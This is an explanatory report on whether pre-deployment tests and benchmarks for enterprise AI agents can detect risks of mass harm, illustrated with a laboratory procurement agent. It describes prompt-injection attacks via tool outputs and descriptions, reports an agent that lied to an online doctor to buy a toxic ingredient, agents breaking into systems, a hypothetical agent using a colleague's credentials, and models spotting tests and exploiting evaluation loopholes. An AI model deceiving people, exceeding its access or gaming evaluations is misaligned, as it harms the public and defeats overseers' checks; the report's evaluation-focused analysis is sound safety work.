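# Can pre-deployment testing of enterprise AI agents detect catastrophic risks to people?

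## Enterprise agents, catastrophic harm and what it means to detect a risk

Pre-deployment testing of an AI agent consists of the trials an organisation runs on it before giving it access to real customers, data and accounts. An agent is a language model with tools and software that let it carry out multi-step tasks, with steps such as searching, filling in forms, running code, sending messages and spending money. An enterprise agent is one that a company or public body uses in its own operations, usually built on someone else's model. Companies test these agents mainly to find out whether they do their job and follow their rules. It is harder to know whether those tests, or the general-purpose benchmarks behind them, could reveal that an agent or its model might help someone kill or injure large numbers of people.

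### One agent, taken apart

A hypothetical company runs research laboratories, and its scientists spend hours every week ordering supplies. The company pays for access to a commercial language model and builds a procurement agent on it. When a scientist types in what an experiment needs, the agent searches suppliers' catalogues, compares prices, checks storeroom stock and drafts a purchase order. It places orders under $2,000 without human approval.

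An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, and by itself it cannot buy a box of gloves. The harness is the software that the company has wrapped around the model to let it buy things. It includes a catalogue search, a login to the purchasing system, a memory of earlier orders, and standing instructions that include a list of items needing a safety officer's signature. The harness also runs the loop, passing each search result or error message back to the model until the order is done. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article on extremists' use of AI, similarly distinguishes agentic systems from plain chatbots by their ability to plan, use digital tools, break a job into parts, retain context and coordinate sub-agents.

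Two organisations are involved in this agent. The developer trained the model and sells access to it. The deployer, here the laboratory company, configured the agent and uses it. (Legal texts can use "deploy" differently. Under California's frontier-AI law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to third parties, which in this example happened before the laboratory company wrote any code.) The developer has never seen the company's purchasing system. The company knows that system well but has little idea what the model could do for a customer with different aims.

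### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Firms that sell agent testing use "catastrophic" for events that could badly damage their clients' businesses. Superagent's *Detect catastrophic failures in enterprise agent deployments*, a vendor's product page, lists three kinds: data leaks, unauthorised actions, and output that breaks a regulation or a contract. The procurement agent could cause all three by sending a supplier the names of unpublished compounds, ordering freezers that nobody approved, and putting a false statement on a customs form. The company would need lawyers and might lose a client, but nobody would die.

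Frontier-AI laws set the bar elsewhere. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to be doing one of these things:

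- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

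In October 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard Kennedy School released a "pre-mortem" of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, a study that imagines the disaster and then works back to its causes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper gave the study's threshold as a terrorism incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damages. He said the group took these figures from frontier-AI laws, and they match California's. But the Belfer definition is narrower because it covers only terrorism, while California's would also cover an agent that escaped its developer's control and caused a disaster no terrorist had planned.

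The threshold of more than 50 casualties is arbitrary. New York first set it at 100 or more people and then lowered it to more than 50, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. Illinois has since adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical to those of the other two states. The EU's AI Act sets a far lower threshold for a different purpose. Its definition of a "serious incident", quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), begins at one death or serious harm to one person's health. The figure of 50 is best read as a marker for events in which a single incident hurts dozens or thousands of people. The billion-dollar half of the definition matters less here, since a cyberattack could destroy that much property without hurting anyone.

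The two meanings also differ in how losses add up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents per unit of use are becoming rarer while the largest single losses are growing. An insurer can pool many moderate losses, but the study argues that once a single loss can far exceed all the others combined, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium to cover it. A company that sees its agent's error rate fall each quarter therefore learns something about ordinary losses but very little about extreme ones.

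There is some overlap, because an unauthorised action could be a step towards mass harm. If the procurement agent can order freezers without the safety officer's signature, it can probably order a dangerous pathogen without it too, and a vendor's test might well catch that flaw. But a person who intends mass harm may never need the agent to break a rule. An employee with the right permissions can submit an order under $2,000 with a plausible justification, and a test for policy violations would not detect it.

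### Three routes from a purchasing agent to mass harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the relevant risks into malicious use and malfunctions, and splits malfunctions into unreliability and loss of control. An enterprise agent could therefore cause catastrophic harm through malicious use, unreliability or loss of control.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of the system to cause harm. That person may be an insider, such as a technician who asks the procurement agent for advice on materials for a weapon and describes the work as ordinary research. An outsider might steal the technician's password, or plant instructions in a supplier's web page for the agent to read and follow. The outsider could also bypass the company and use the same model through their own account. Because of this last possibility, questions about enterprise agents often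 become questions about the models they run on.

An agent can take an unsanctioned action without anyone intending harm. Suppose an agent must keep a cold store full, an approval step blocks it, and it finds a colleague's saved credentials and uses those. Something broadly similar has already happened on a larger scale. Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went rogue and broke into hundreds of company and government systems, some American and some Australian. The same article treats the first big AI-enabled tragedy as still to come.

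The remaining way an agent could cause mass harm is by mistake, and that can happen only where lives already depend on the system. If the laboratory company also makes injectable drugs for hospitals, an agent that orders the wrong grade of an ingredient could hurt patients. To hurt more than 50 of them, the mistake would have to get past quality control and happen repeatedly before anyone noticed.

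From here on, this report focuses mainly on misuse. One reason is that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the actual harm from misuse and crime as substantial, with incident numbers still rising fast, and the current harm from failures in critical systems as limited. However, most of that misuse is nowhere near causing mass casualties, and the same assessment calls the likelihood of catastrophic risks uncertain. The stronger reason is that someone who wants to cause mass casualties will work around obstacles, whereas an accident would cause them only through a series of coincidences.

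*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a standard formula that shows where a model could make a difference:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

As a hypothetical example, if there are 10 attempted attacks in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success causes 200 casualties, the expected harm is 20 casualties. A model that doubles both the number of people who feel able to try and their chance of success raises the expected harm to 80 casualties, even though each successful attack still causes 200. The paper makes a similar judgement about AI-assisted attack planning. It predicts more capable actors and better plans, but still limited severity, because major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. A test can give some indication of the success rate by checking whether the model helps with the hard steps. It is difficult to see how any test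 of an agent could measure the attempt rate, which depends on who the potential attackers are and what they want.

Analysts disagree about how much weight this worry deserves. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and quotes the complaint that many claims in this area are shaped more by speculative worst cases than by demonstrated use. Homeland Security Newswire's commentary *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports its author's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who described using major commercial models for help with weapons, tactics and the study of failed attacks. These are recollections from people who have left the group, and it is hard to tell from them how much the models added. The commentary also accepts that the documented cases have not reached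 the mass-casualty threshold. The two pieces therefore disagree more about where the trend leads than about what has happened so far, and pre-deployment testing tries to find out where it leads before an attack happens.

### Can it, will it, how often

Whether the procurement agent could contribute to such an attack depends on four properties, which tests often run together.

Capability is what the model can do at its best, which might include working out why a difficult laboratory procedure keeps failing and explaining the fix to someone without training. Propensity is how it tends to behave, including whether it goes along with a suspicious request or takes a forbidden shortcut that nobody asked for. Affordance is what the setting makes possible, which for this agent means the purchasing login, the $2,000 limit and the suppliers who already trust the company. A safeguard is anything that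 limits harmful use, from the model's trained refusals to the safety officer's signature.

These properties can vary separately. A weak model in the same harness will give poor advice on weapons, but it can still place an order that a malicious expert has written out. Removing a strong model's purchasing login stops it from buying anything but doesn't make its advice worse. A test result about the model is therefore not a result about the agent, or vice versa.

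Casper lists several safeguards that act at different points and that a developer can combine when it controls all access to its model. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data lowers the model's capability, and training it to refuse changes its propensity. Monitors on inputs, outputs and whole sequences of actions try to block harmful outputs without changing the model, and account monitoring identifies users who keep returning to the same dangerous subject. He considers the full set quite strong, though imperfect, and expects a very large AI-enabled attack to come through a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and strip of its refusals. He also points out that a model that can help with legitimate virology experiments can probably help with harmful ones, a trade-off that would immediately affect a laboratory company.

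*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can cause harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to use its capabilities for harm. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the intent, so the second kind of test is mostly about whether the model complies when that person pushes it to cause harm. An agent could pass every test for harmful behaviour of its own and still help someone who wants to do harm.

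A single demonstration that a system can fail does not establish how often it will. Homeland Security Newswire reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got workable plans for terrorist attacks from four leading chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each system therefore complied at least once for people who were trying, but it remains unclear in what share of attempts the systems complied, and whether the plans were any better than what a determined person could put together from other sources. Frequency matters more as use grows. If the laboratory company's scientists send the agent 300 requests a week, or 15,600 a year, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests will happen about three times every two years.

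### Missed dangers and false alarms

A test detects a danger only if the danger's presence would change the result. Suppose a company tries its purchasing agent on 500 sample orders, first with a model that could coach a novice through building a weapon and then with one that could not. If both versions fill 490 of the orders correctly, the company learns that both are good at purchasing but can't tell from the results which model could help someone build a weapon.

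In this way a test can miss a danger, passing an agent that could contribute to the harm in use. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, in which the test flags an agent that would have contributed nothing. The procurement agent might fail a safety test because it explained the toxicity of a common solvent, which any textbook also covers. California's exclusion of publicly accessible information guards against such false alarms. A false alarm is the less serious mistake. It delays deployment or leaves the company with an agent that refuses too many honest requests, and the company usually finds out. A missed danger may stay invisible until the attack, and most of the people it hurts will have had no say in the test.

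Finding a danger is easier than showing that there is none, and the reason is partly one of logic. Let X stand for every combination of user, request, tools and settings that the agent could meet in use, and let D(x) mean that the agent gives dangerous help in situation x. To find a danger, a tester needs a single case:

there is some x in X for which D(x) is true.

To clear the agent, the tester needs this:

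for every x in X, D(x) is false.

An enterprise agent can meet an enormous range of situations in deployment, including some created by people searching for a request that gets harmful help. Testers try only a small sample, so a rare failure remains possible even after a long run without one. They may also miss a phrasing that gets past the agent's refusals, or put in less effort than a patient attacker would. A harmful answer found in testing indicates a real risk only if the test situation resembles one in deployment and the help would matter to the person who gets it. Such a finding is still easier to verify than the absence of risk, because a tester can check one suspicious answer with an expert in an afternoon, while nobody can check every answer the agent has yet to give.

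Testers can sometimes reasonably clear an agent. If a model fails at an easy step that every version of a plan requires, even after testers have tried hard to draw the ability out, they have decent grounds to think it cannot supply the whole plan. That argument worked better when models were weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after pre-deployment testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not demonstrated the danger either, but the developers accepted a possible false alarm to avoid missing a real danger. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real-world deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model that passes a test may still behave differently in use.

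## How companies test an agent before putting it to work

Many companies check only informally whether an agent does its job and follows their rules. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in pilot or full use and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. People could check the work partly because the agents were simple, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

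Other surveys are less reassuring. Of the 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026), seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their agents, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer, though a trade outlet's survey gives only a rough proportion. Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, offers a likely reason in TechTarget's *AI agent security*. He says many teams test an agent "on the happy path", where nothing goes wrong, and far fewer try hidden instructions, ambiguous orders or failing tools. In *please test your ai agents like at all*, Forrester says the bare minimum is for somebody to have used every feature, and recommends adding red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

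Sometimes nobody is responsible for testing, because employees without engineering training can now build an agent by describing it in ordinary language. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe one such agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, nobody knew. Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software rechecks on a schedule, such as whether the agent can reach its documents, its tools work and it has a named owner. Their prototype reached the expected verdict in all six scenarios they wrote for it. The contract checks whether an agent still works but doesn't cover what a malicious user could do with it.

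### From a written boundary to a verdict

A fuller process has six steps: the company states what the agent may do, writes test scenarios, runs them in a sandbox, judges the results, applies a pass mark and decides whether to deploy the agent. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a detailed version for regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. For the laboratory company's procurement agent, the process would go roughly as follows.

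The company starts with an *operational envelope*, the space within which it authorises and tests the agent. Tuan and Sanyal write it as a tuple of five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

- Π, the permission boundary, lists the actions the agent may take, such as searching catalogues and placing orders under $2,000.
- Σ, the domain scope, lists the subjects it may reason about, such as laboratory supplies and stock levels.
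- Φ, the safety properties, are conditions that must hold in every run, such as never ordering a listed item without the safety officer's signature.
- Γ, the governance constraints, are the regulations that limit its decisions, such as customs rules.
- Λ, the autonomy level, runs from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone and reports afterwards. The procurement agent sits at about L2, where an agent acts within set limits and hands over cases it is unsure of.

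Next, software generates scenarios from an *ontology*, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and business measures. The algorithm works through the ontology and the envelope in order:

1. For each regulation, it writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which the agent should reject a violation. If the rule contains a number, it adds cases just above and below. Treated this way, the procurement agent's spending limit would produce orders of $1,999 and $2,001.
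2. For each business measure, it writes scenarios that ask the agent to calculate or interpret the figure.
3. For each action in the permission boundary, it writes attacks, such as attempts to override the agent's instructions or get round a check.
4. It removes duplicates.

This is the design. Tuan and Sanyal's own platform still fills in templates, which people then curate.

The algorithm derives its attacks from the list of permitted actions, so it does not test for misuse through other actions. For example, the procurement agent's list does not include answering a scientist's technical question. The algorithm would therefore generate no attack that tests this, although the model behind the agent may well answer.

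The agent then works through the scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment with controlled tools, where no order reaches a real supplier. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends running the whole workflow in a staging environment that mirrors the real one and logging every step. Its checklist also includes deciding beforehand what needs human review and how to roll back a bad release.

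A second language model judges the agent's response against a rubric and returns a pass or fail, a score between 0 and 1, and a reason. The rubric covers regulatory compliance, accuracy about the industry, staying within the envelope and resistance to manipulation.

The verdict depends on the share of scenarios the agent passes. At 95% or more, the agent is "Approved". From 80% up to 95%, it is "Conditional", and a senior person must review it before release. Below 80%, it is "Rejected", and the software blocks deployment.

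Suppose the procurement agent passes 29 of 30 scenarios. Its pass rate is 96.7%, so it gets approval regardless of which scenario it failed. The failure could have been a misread delivery date or an unsigned order for a pathogen. The envelope is strict within each run, which complies only if every step satisfies every condition, but the verdict depends only on how many runs comply. Thirty scenarios are also too few to show much about rare failures. Tuan and Sanyal call their thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents.

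### What the pilot found

Tuan and Sanyal ran a pilot to see whether an ontology produces better test suites than simpler methods. They compared four ways of prompting a model to write test scenarios. The plain prompt gave the model only the agent's role and industry. The persona method, which they treat as the dominant commercial approach, crossed five types of user with six categories of scenario. The third method supplied chunks of text retrieved from the ontology, and the fourth supplied the full structured ontology. They applied each method three times to five combinations of industry and country, which produced 60 suites of 30 scenarios, or 1,800 scenarios.

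They measured the suites against 125 regulatory requirements taken from primary legal sources. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold for classifying overdue loans. For each fault, they checked whether the suite contained a scenario that should reveal it, and whether running that scenario did.

| Method | Requirements covered | Faults a scenario should reveal | Faults caught in execution |
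|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Persona | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Retrieved text | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Full ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The full ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for the persona method. That difference was statistically significant, and it appeared again when two other models wrote the scenarios. The ontology also covered more than the plain prompt and the retrieved text, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its highest average was 59%, in healthcare, which is far below the 95% coverage that Tuan and Sanyal require for a valid certificate.

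Fault detection is closer to what a company needs from a test, and the ontology showed no advantage in it. The four methods did not differ significantly in how many faults their scenarios should have revealed (p = 0.891), and when the researchers ran the scenarios, the ontology-based method had the lowest detection rate. Every method missed at least 43% of the faults. The faults were ordinary business errors that the researchers had planted, in the industries they had built the tests for.

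The more favourable numbers also warrant caution. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the scenarios in the main pilot, and it was still the judge when other models wrote them. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The deployment gate and the software for running the simulations are only proposals. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% needed for approval.

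*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, decides whether a new version of its customer-service agent can replace the current one. The new version first goes through simulated conversations based on the latest operating procedures. The simulator records whether a refund actually went through, rather than relying on the agent's claim. An external model helps inspect the transcripts for errors, and the combined score must at least match the current version's. The new version then goes through a live comparison with the current one and needs a person's approval.

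Keeta's inspection of transcripts proved important. The first version of its in-house model completed far more simulated cases than the untuned model it came from, but it also produced more confirmed failures. Five rounds of retraining cut the rate of bad cases from 6.42% to 1.97%, while accuracy in the simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. A company that measured only task success would have missed most of that improvement. But parity with the old version is a relative standard, so if both versions could coach someone through building a weapon, the new one could still pass.

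### The attacks that company tests include

Tuan and Sanyal sort hostile scenarios into six categories. Here is what each might involve for the procurement agent:

| Category | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A supplier's web page contains text telling the agent to ignore its instructions |
| Data exfiltration | A user asks for another laboratory's confidential orders |
| Regulatory bypass | A user presses the agent to skip a customs declaration |
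| Role confusion | A technician asks it to approve something only a manager may approve |
| Boundary manipulation | A user splits a $6,000 purchase into four orders of $1,500 |
| Social engineering | A user pretends to be the safety officer |

All four methods covered 88–91% of these categories, but no category concerns whether the agent or its model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a large-scale cyberattack. A scenario about forged approval might involve a dangerous item, but the agent would pass or fail based on whether it followed the approval rule.

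The method could do somewhat better if the company added relevant laws to its ontology. If a regulation restricts who may buy a certain organism, the algorithm will write a scenario where an unauthorised person tries to buy it. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that any regulation missing from the ontology leaves a systematic blind spot. But even if the ontology included every purchasing law, the resulting scenarios would test only purchasing, and much of the help a weapon-maker might want from a model is advice.

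*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes scoring enterprise agents on 12 dimensions, including the authority the agent acts under, policy enforcement, the reliability of retrieved documents, memory, tool safety, human oversight, audit records and behaviour when something fails. Evaluators define the agent's boundary and the controls it needs, build scenarios, examine each step of its behaviour, and score every dimension from 0 ("uncontrolled") to 4 ("assured"). High-risk dimensions should reach 3 or 4 before the agent goes into production. Because each dimension is scored separately, a high score for business value can't make up for poor control of payments, as it could in a single pass rate.

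Sure focuses mainly on the moment just before an action takes effect. In one example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, but company policy requires extra approval for payments above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the surrounding system must hold it and keep a record proving that it did. The examples are illustrative, and Sure reports no trial of the framework on a working agent.

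CAGE-1 also has criteria for procurement agents. Evaluators check where the agent got its information, which version of the contract it used, how it routed approvals and handled conflicts, and whether it followed supplier policy and preserved evidence. An order for a dangerous pathogen could meet all these criteria if the supplier was on the approved list and the right person had signed.

### Public tests of hijacked agents

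Researchers have also built public benchmarks for agent security. AgentDojo, published in 2024, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). For example, an agent might be handling a user's banking or travel bookings when one of its tools returns text containing an attacker's request. The benchmark then checks the simulated environment to see whether the attacker succeeded, for example in moving money. In InjecAgent, another 2024 benchmark, attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent 24% of the time, and 47% of the time with an added hacking prompt.

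Newer models resist the old attacks better. In *AutoDojo* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter cut that to zero but also lowered the agent's success on legitimate tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo's newly generated attacks still got through the filter in 8.2% of cases. So testing with a well-known public set of attacks may mainly show a company that the model resists those attacks.

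*AutoDojo* also found that vague requests make an agent easier to hijack. In banking tasks with Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defence, generated attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the action. "Order what this experiment needs" is also a vague request.

Test results also depend on where the attacker puts the text. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models and put identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Moving the text reversed the safety ranking of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. For Gemini-3-Flash, attack success rose from 8.8% in tool outputs to 74.6% in tool descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 it fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Most models showed smaller gaps. For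 the median model, the usual test, which covers only tool outputs, gave a rate just 1.4 percentage points below the higher of the two, but a company can't tell in advance whether its model is an exception.

### Public tests of harmful requests

AgentHarm, presented in 2025, covers users who want to cause harm, rather than users who are victims of prompt injection. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, and Tuan and Sanyal quote its finding that leading models were "surprisingly compliant".

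*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that in AgentHarm, a judge model uses a rubric for each task to give the agent a harm score from 0 to 1, based on how much of the task it completed. A separate judge looks for a refusal anywhere in the run, since an agent may start a task and stop halfway. Using both measures helps distinguish an agent that complies competently from one that agrees and then fails.

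A refusal can make an agent look safer than it is. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals of AgentHarm prompts by the reason the model gives, and some models say only that they lack the necessary tool. Such refusals could disappear once a company connects the tool. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found a similar problem. Five proprietary configurations carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases, compared with 17.5–91.6% for the other models. But three of the five also completed only 24.2–65.5% of matching harmless tasks, so their low rates of harmful action came partly from not completing tasks.

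The study with the most realistic setting is *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping. The researchers drew up 144 misuse tasks from six laws and regulations and 34 official disclosures of violations, then expanded them into 1,381 variants across 27 commercial apps. More than a third of the original tasks involve harassment or abuse, and others involve fraud, false information and manipulated reviews. Only about eight (5.4%) concern illegal or regulated activities such as buying restricted materials.

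The researchers tested agents at three levels. In the simplest test, they showed the agent a phone's home screen and a harmful request, and recorded whether its first response was a refusal. In the second, the agent predicted each step of a task that a person had already recorded, which checked whether it could complete the task. In the most realistic test, five agents attempted 50 tasks on a physical phone with real apps. A person approved every action and could block the final harmful one, such as sending an abusive message.

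On the real phone, the agents completed 68.8% of the tasks on average, but results varied widely by model. AutoGLM-Phone, an open-source model, completed 96% and refused none. Gemini-3.1-Pro completed 86%, while GPT-5.4-medium completed 6% and refused 76%. The recorded-step test gave much lower completion rates because it accepted only the recorded route, but in 89.6% of cases the two tests agreed on whether the agent had refused. A company could therefore use the cheaper recorded-step test to estimate roughly how often an agent refuses, but it would underestimate what the agent can do.

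Commercial models refused openly malicious requests more often than harmful requests that looked ordinary. At the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of harassment tasks but only 5.9% of tasks involving false information. One small open-source model recognised more than two-thirds of the requests as harmful when asked to judge them, but refused none when given them as tasks. A company that checks refusals in a chat window may therefore judge the agent it builds on the same model too favourably.

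The most alarming result comes from a single run, in which Claude-Opus-4.8 invented a medical history, got a prescription from an online doctor and bought an ingredient for a highly toxic substance. Sun and colleagues believe this is the first documented real-world case of an agent procuring controlled materials of this kind. The run is good evidence that an agent may deceive a person to complete a harmful purchase, but much weaker evidence that the agent let anyone do something they couldn't already do. The researchers completed the 50 phone tasks by hand in an average of 78 seconds each, and the study did not test whether a model could help with the harder work of turning materials into a weapon.

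### When an ordinary fault could lead to mass harm

Company tests and public benchmarks can reveal that an agent leaks private data, can be hijacked by planted instructions, or has broader permissions than its job requires. Most such faults would cost a company money or embarrass it, but some affect security. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that ran a customer-screening agent in "shadow mode", alongside the normal process. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a UN sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, because a badly configured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Tuan and Sanyal credit their simulation gate with catching the mistake, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the gate is still a proposed design. Ordinary compliance tests are well suited to finding this kind of error, which could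 in some cases help finance an attack.

Whether a fault could injure many people depends mostly on what the agent can access. A hospital might use an agent to read referral letters and book appointments. If a hidden instruction in a letter takes over the agent, patients may lose their privacy or miss treatment. If the agent can also edit a dosing table that every ward uses, the same fault could lead to a single wrong entry that affects hundreds of patients before anyone notices. Similarly, a water utility's agent could harm more people if it can change a treatment plant's settings than if it only drafts repair orders.

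Even then, mass harm would require other protections to fail. A pharmacist might question the dose, or an alarm that works independently of the agent might shut down the plant. A useful test would include those protections and check whether the bad instruction gets past them. In TechTarget, Hunt recommends basing an agent's freedom on how much damage it could do, whether people could reverse its actions, and how easily they could observe them. He suggests starting with read-only access. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance adds that "instruction is not containment", so telling an agent to leave the dosing table alone is no substitute for removing its access.

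The hospital or utility can test for this route to mass harm better than the model's developer can, because it knows who can edit the table, which changes take effect automatically and how long staff would need to reverse them. An injection benchmark with simulated bank accounts would record the same failure for the booking agent and the dosing agent, and the hospital would have to recognise that the dosing agent's failure could kill people.

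## What general-purpose benchmarks reveal about dangerous capabilities

The laboratory company's procurement agent could pass every purchasing test and still run on a model that can guide someone through building a weapon. The benchmark scores that developers publish with a new model are an easy place to look for that ability. A general-purpose benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which testers use to compare models on broad abilities. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers 57 subjects with questions from academic and professional exams.

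A benchmark like this could provide direct information about catastrophic misuse by including questions on dangerous subjects, but it includes almost none. It does provide indirect information, because models that score well on ordinary science tend to score well on dangerous science too. However, this pattern describes models in general much better than it describes any particular model.

### How many questions concern weapons

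In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted 194,955 questions across six benchmarks. They chose five that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions.

The researchers used the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act as their standard. It lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for developers of the most powerful models to evaluate. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Gemini-2.5-Flash matched their labels better than two other models, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers then used it to label the whole collection.

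| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
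| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares are averages across the six benchmarks, and one question can have several labels, so they don't add up to 100%.

Of the 194,955 questions, 17 are about weapons, or about one in 11,500, and 16 of those come from MMLU. A model could get all 16 right or all 16 wrong without visibly changing its MMLU score.

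Prandi and colleagues also give a higher figure, 1.7% of questions, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by including related categories such as lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. More than half of these 3,396 questions have the harmful-use label, and nearly all of those come from Humanity's Last Exam. In that benchmark, the judge model applied the harmful-use and hallucination labels to 1,852 questions each and the unreliability label to 1,855. Such close counts suggest that it often applied all three together regardless of the question's content, so the figure of 17 is probably the better guide.

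The study has other limits. It left out coding and mathematics benchmarks on the grounds that they have little direct relevance to safety, although writing software exploits requires coding. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions, so the raw totals mostly describe MMLU, and many of its "hallucination" questions are ordinary exam questions where a wrong answer is counted as a hallucination. The six benchmarks also exclude specialised tests such as SecureBio, a biosecurity test that appears in the study's survey of developers and on which OpenAI and Anthropic both report results. The zeros therefore describe the general benchmarks in developers' public reports, not everything that developers test.

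Labelling errors are a smaller worry. The judge model found about three-quarters of the experts' capability labels. Even if it had missed nine out of ten weapons questions, the true total would be only 170.

Counting the weapons questions in a general-purpose benchmark isn't enough to show whether it reveals dangerous capabilities. A novice who wants to make a chemical weapon would need to understand reaction rates, but a question about reaction rates isn't labeled as a weapons question. Researchers can measure whether scores on such questions correlate with dangerous knowledge.

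### When a general score predicts a dangerous one

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured it while investigating a different problem. They suspected that many "safety" benchmarks simply reward more capable models, which would let a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. To check, they needed a single number for each model's general ability. They computed it as follows:

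1. They put the scores of *m* models on *b* general benchmarks into a table *B*, where *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*.
2. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.
3. They found the direction in which the models differed most, known as the first principal component or PC₁, and measured how far along it each model lay:

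capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. This measures how similarly two tests rank the models, from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for reversed ones.

The main analysis covered 26 chat models and 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU. The single direction accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' scores, so models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

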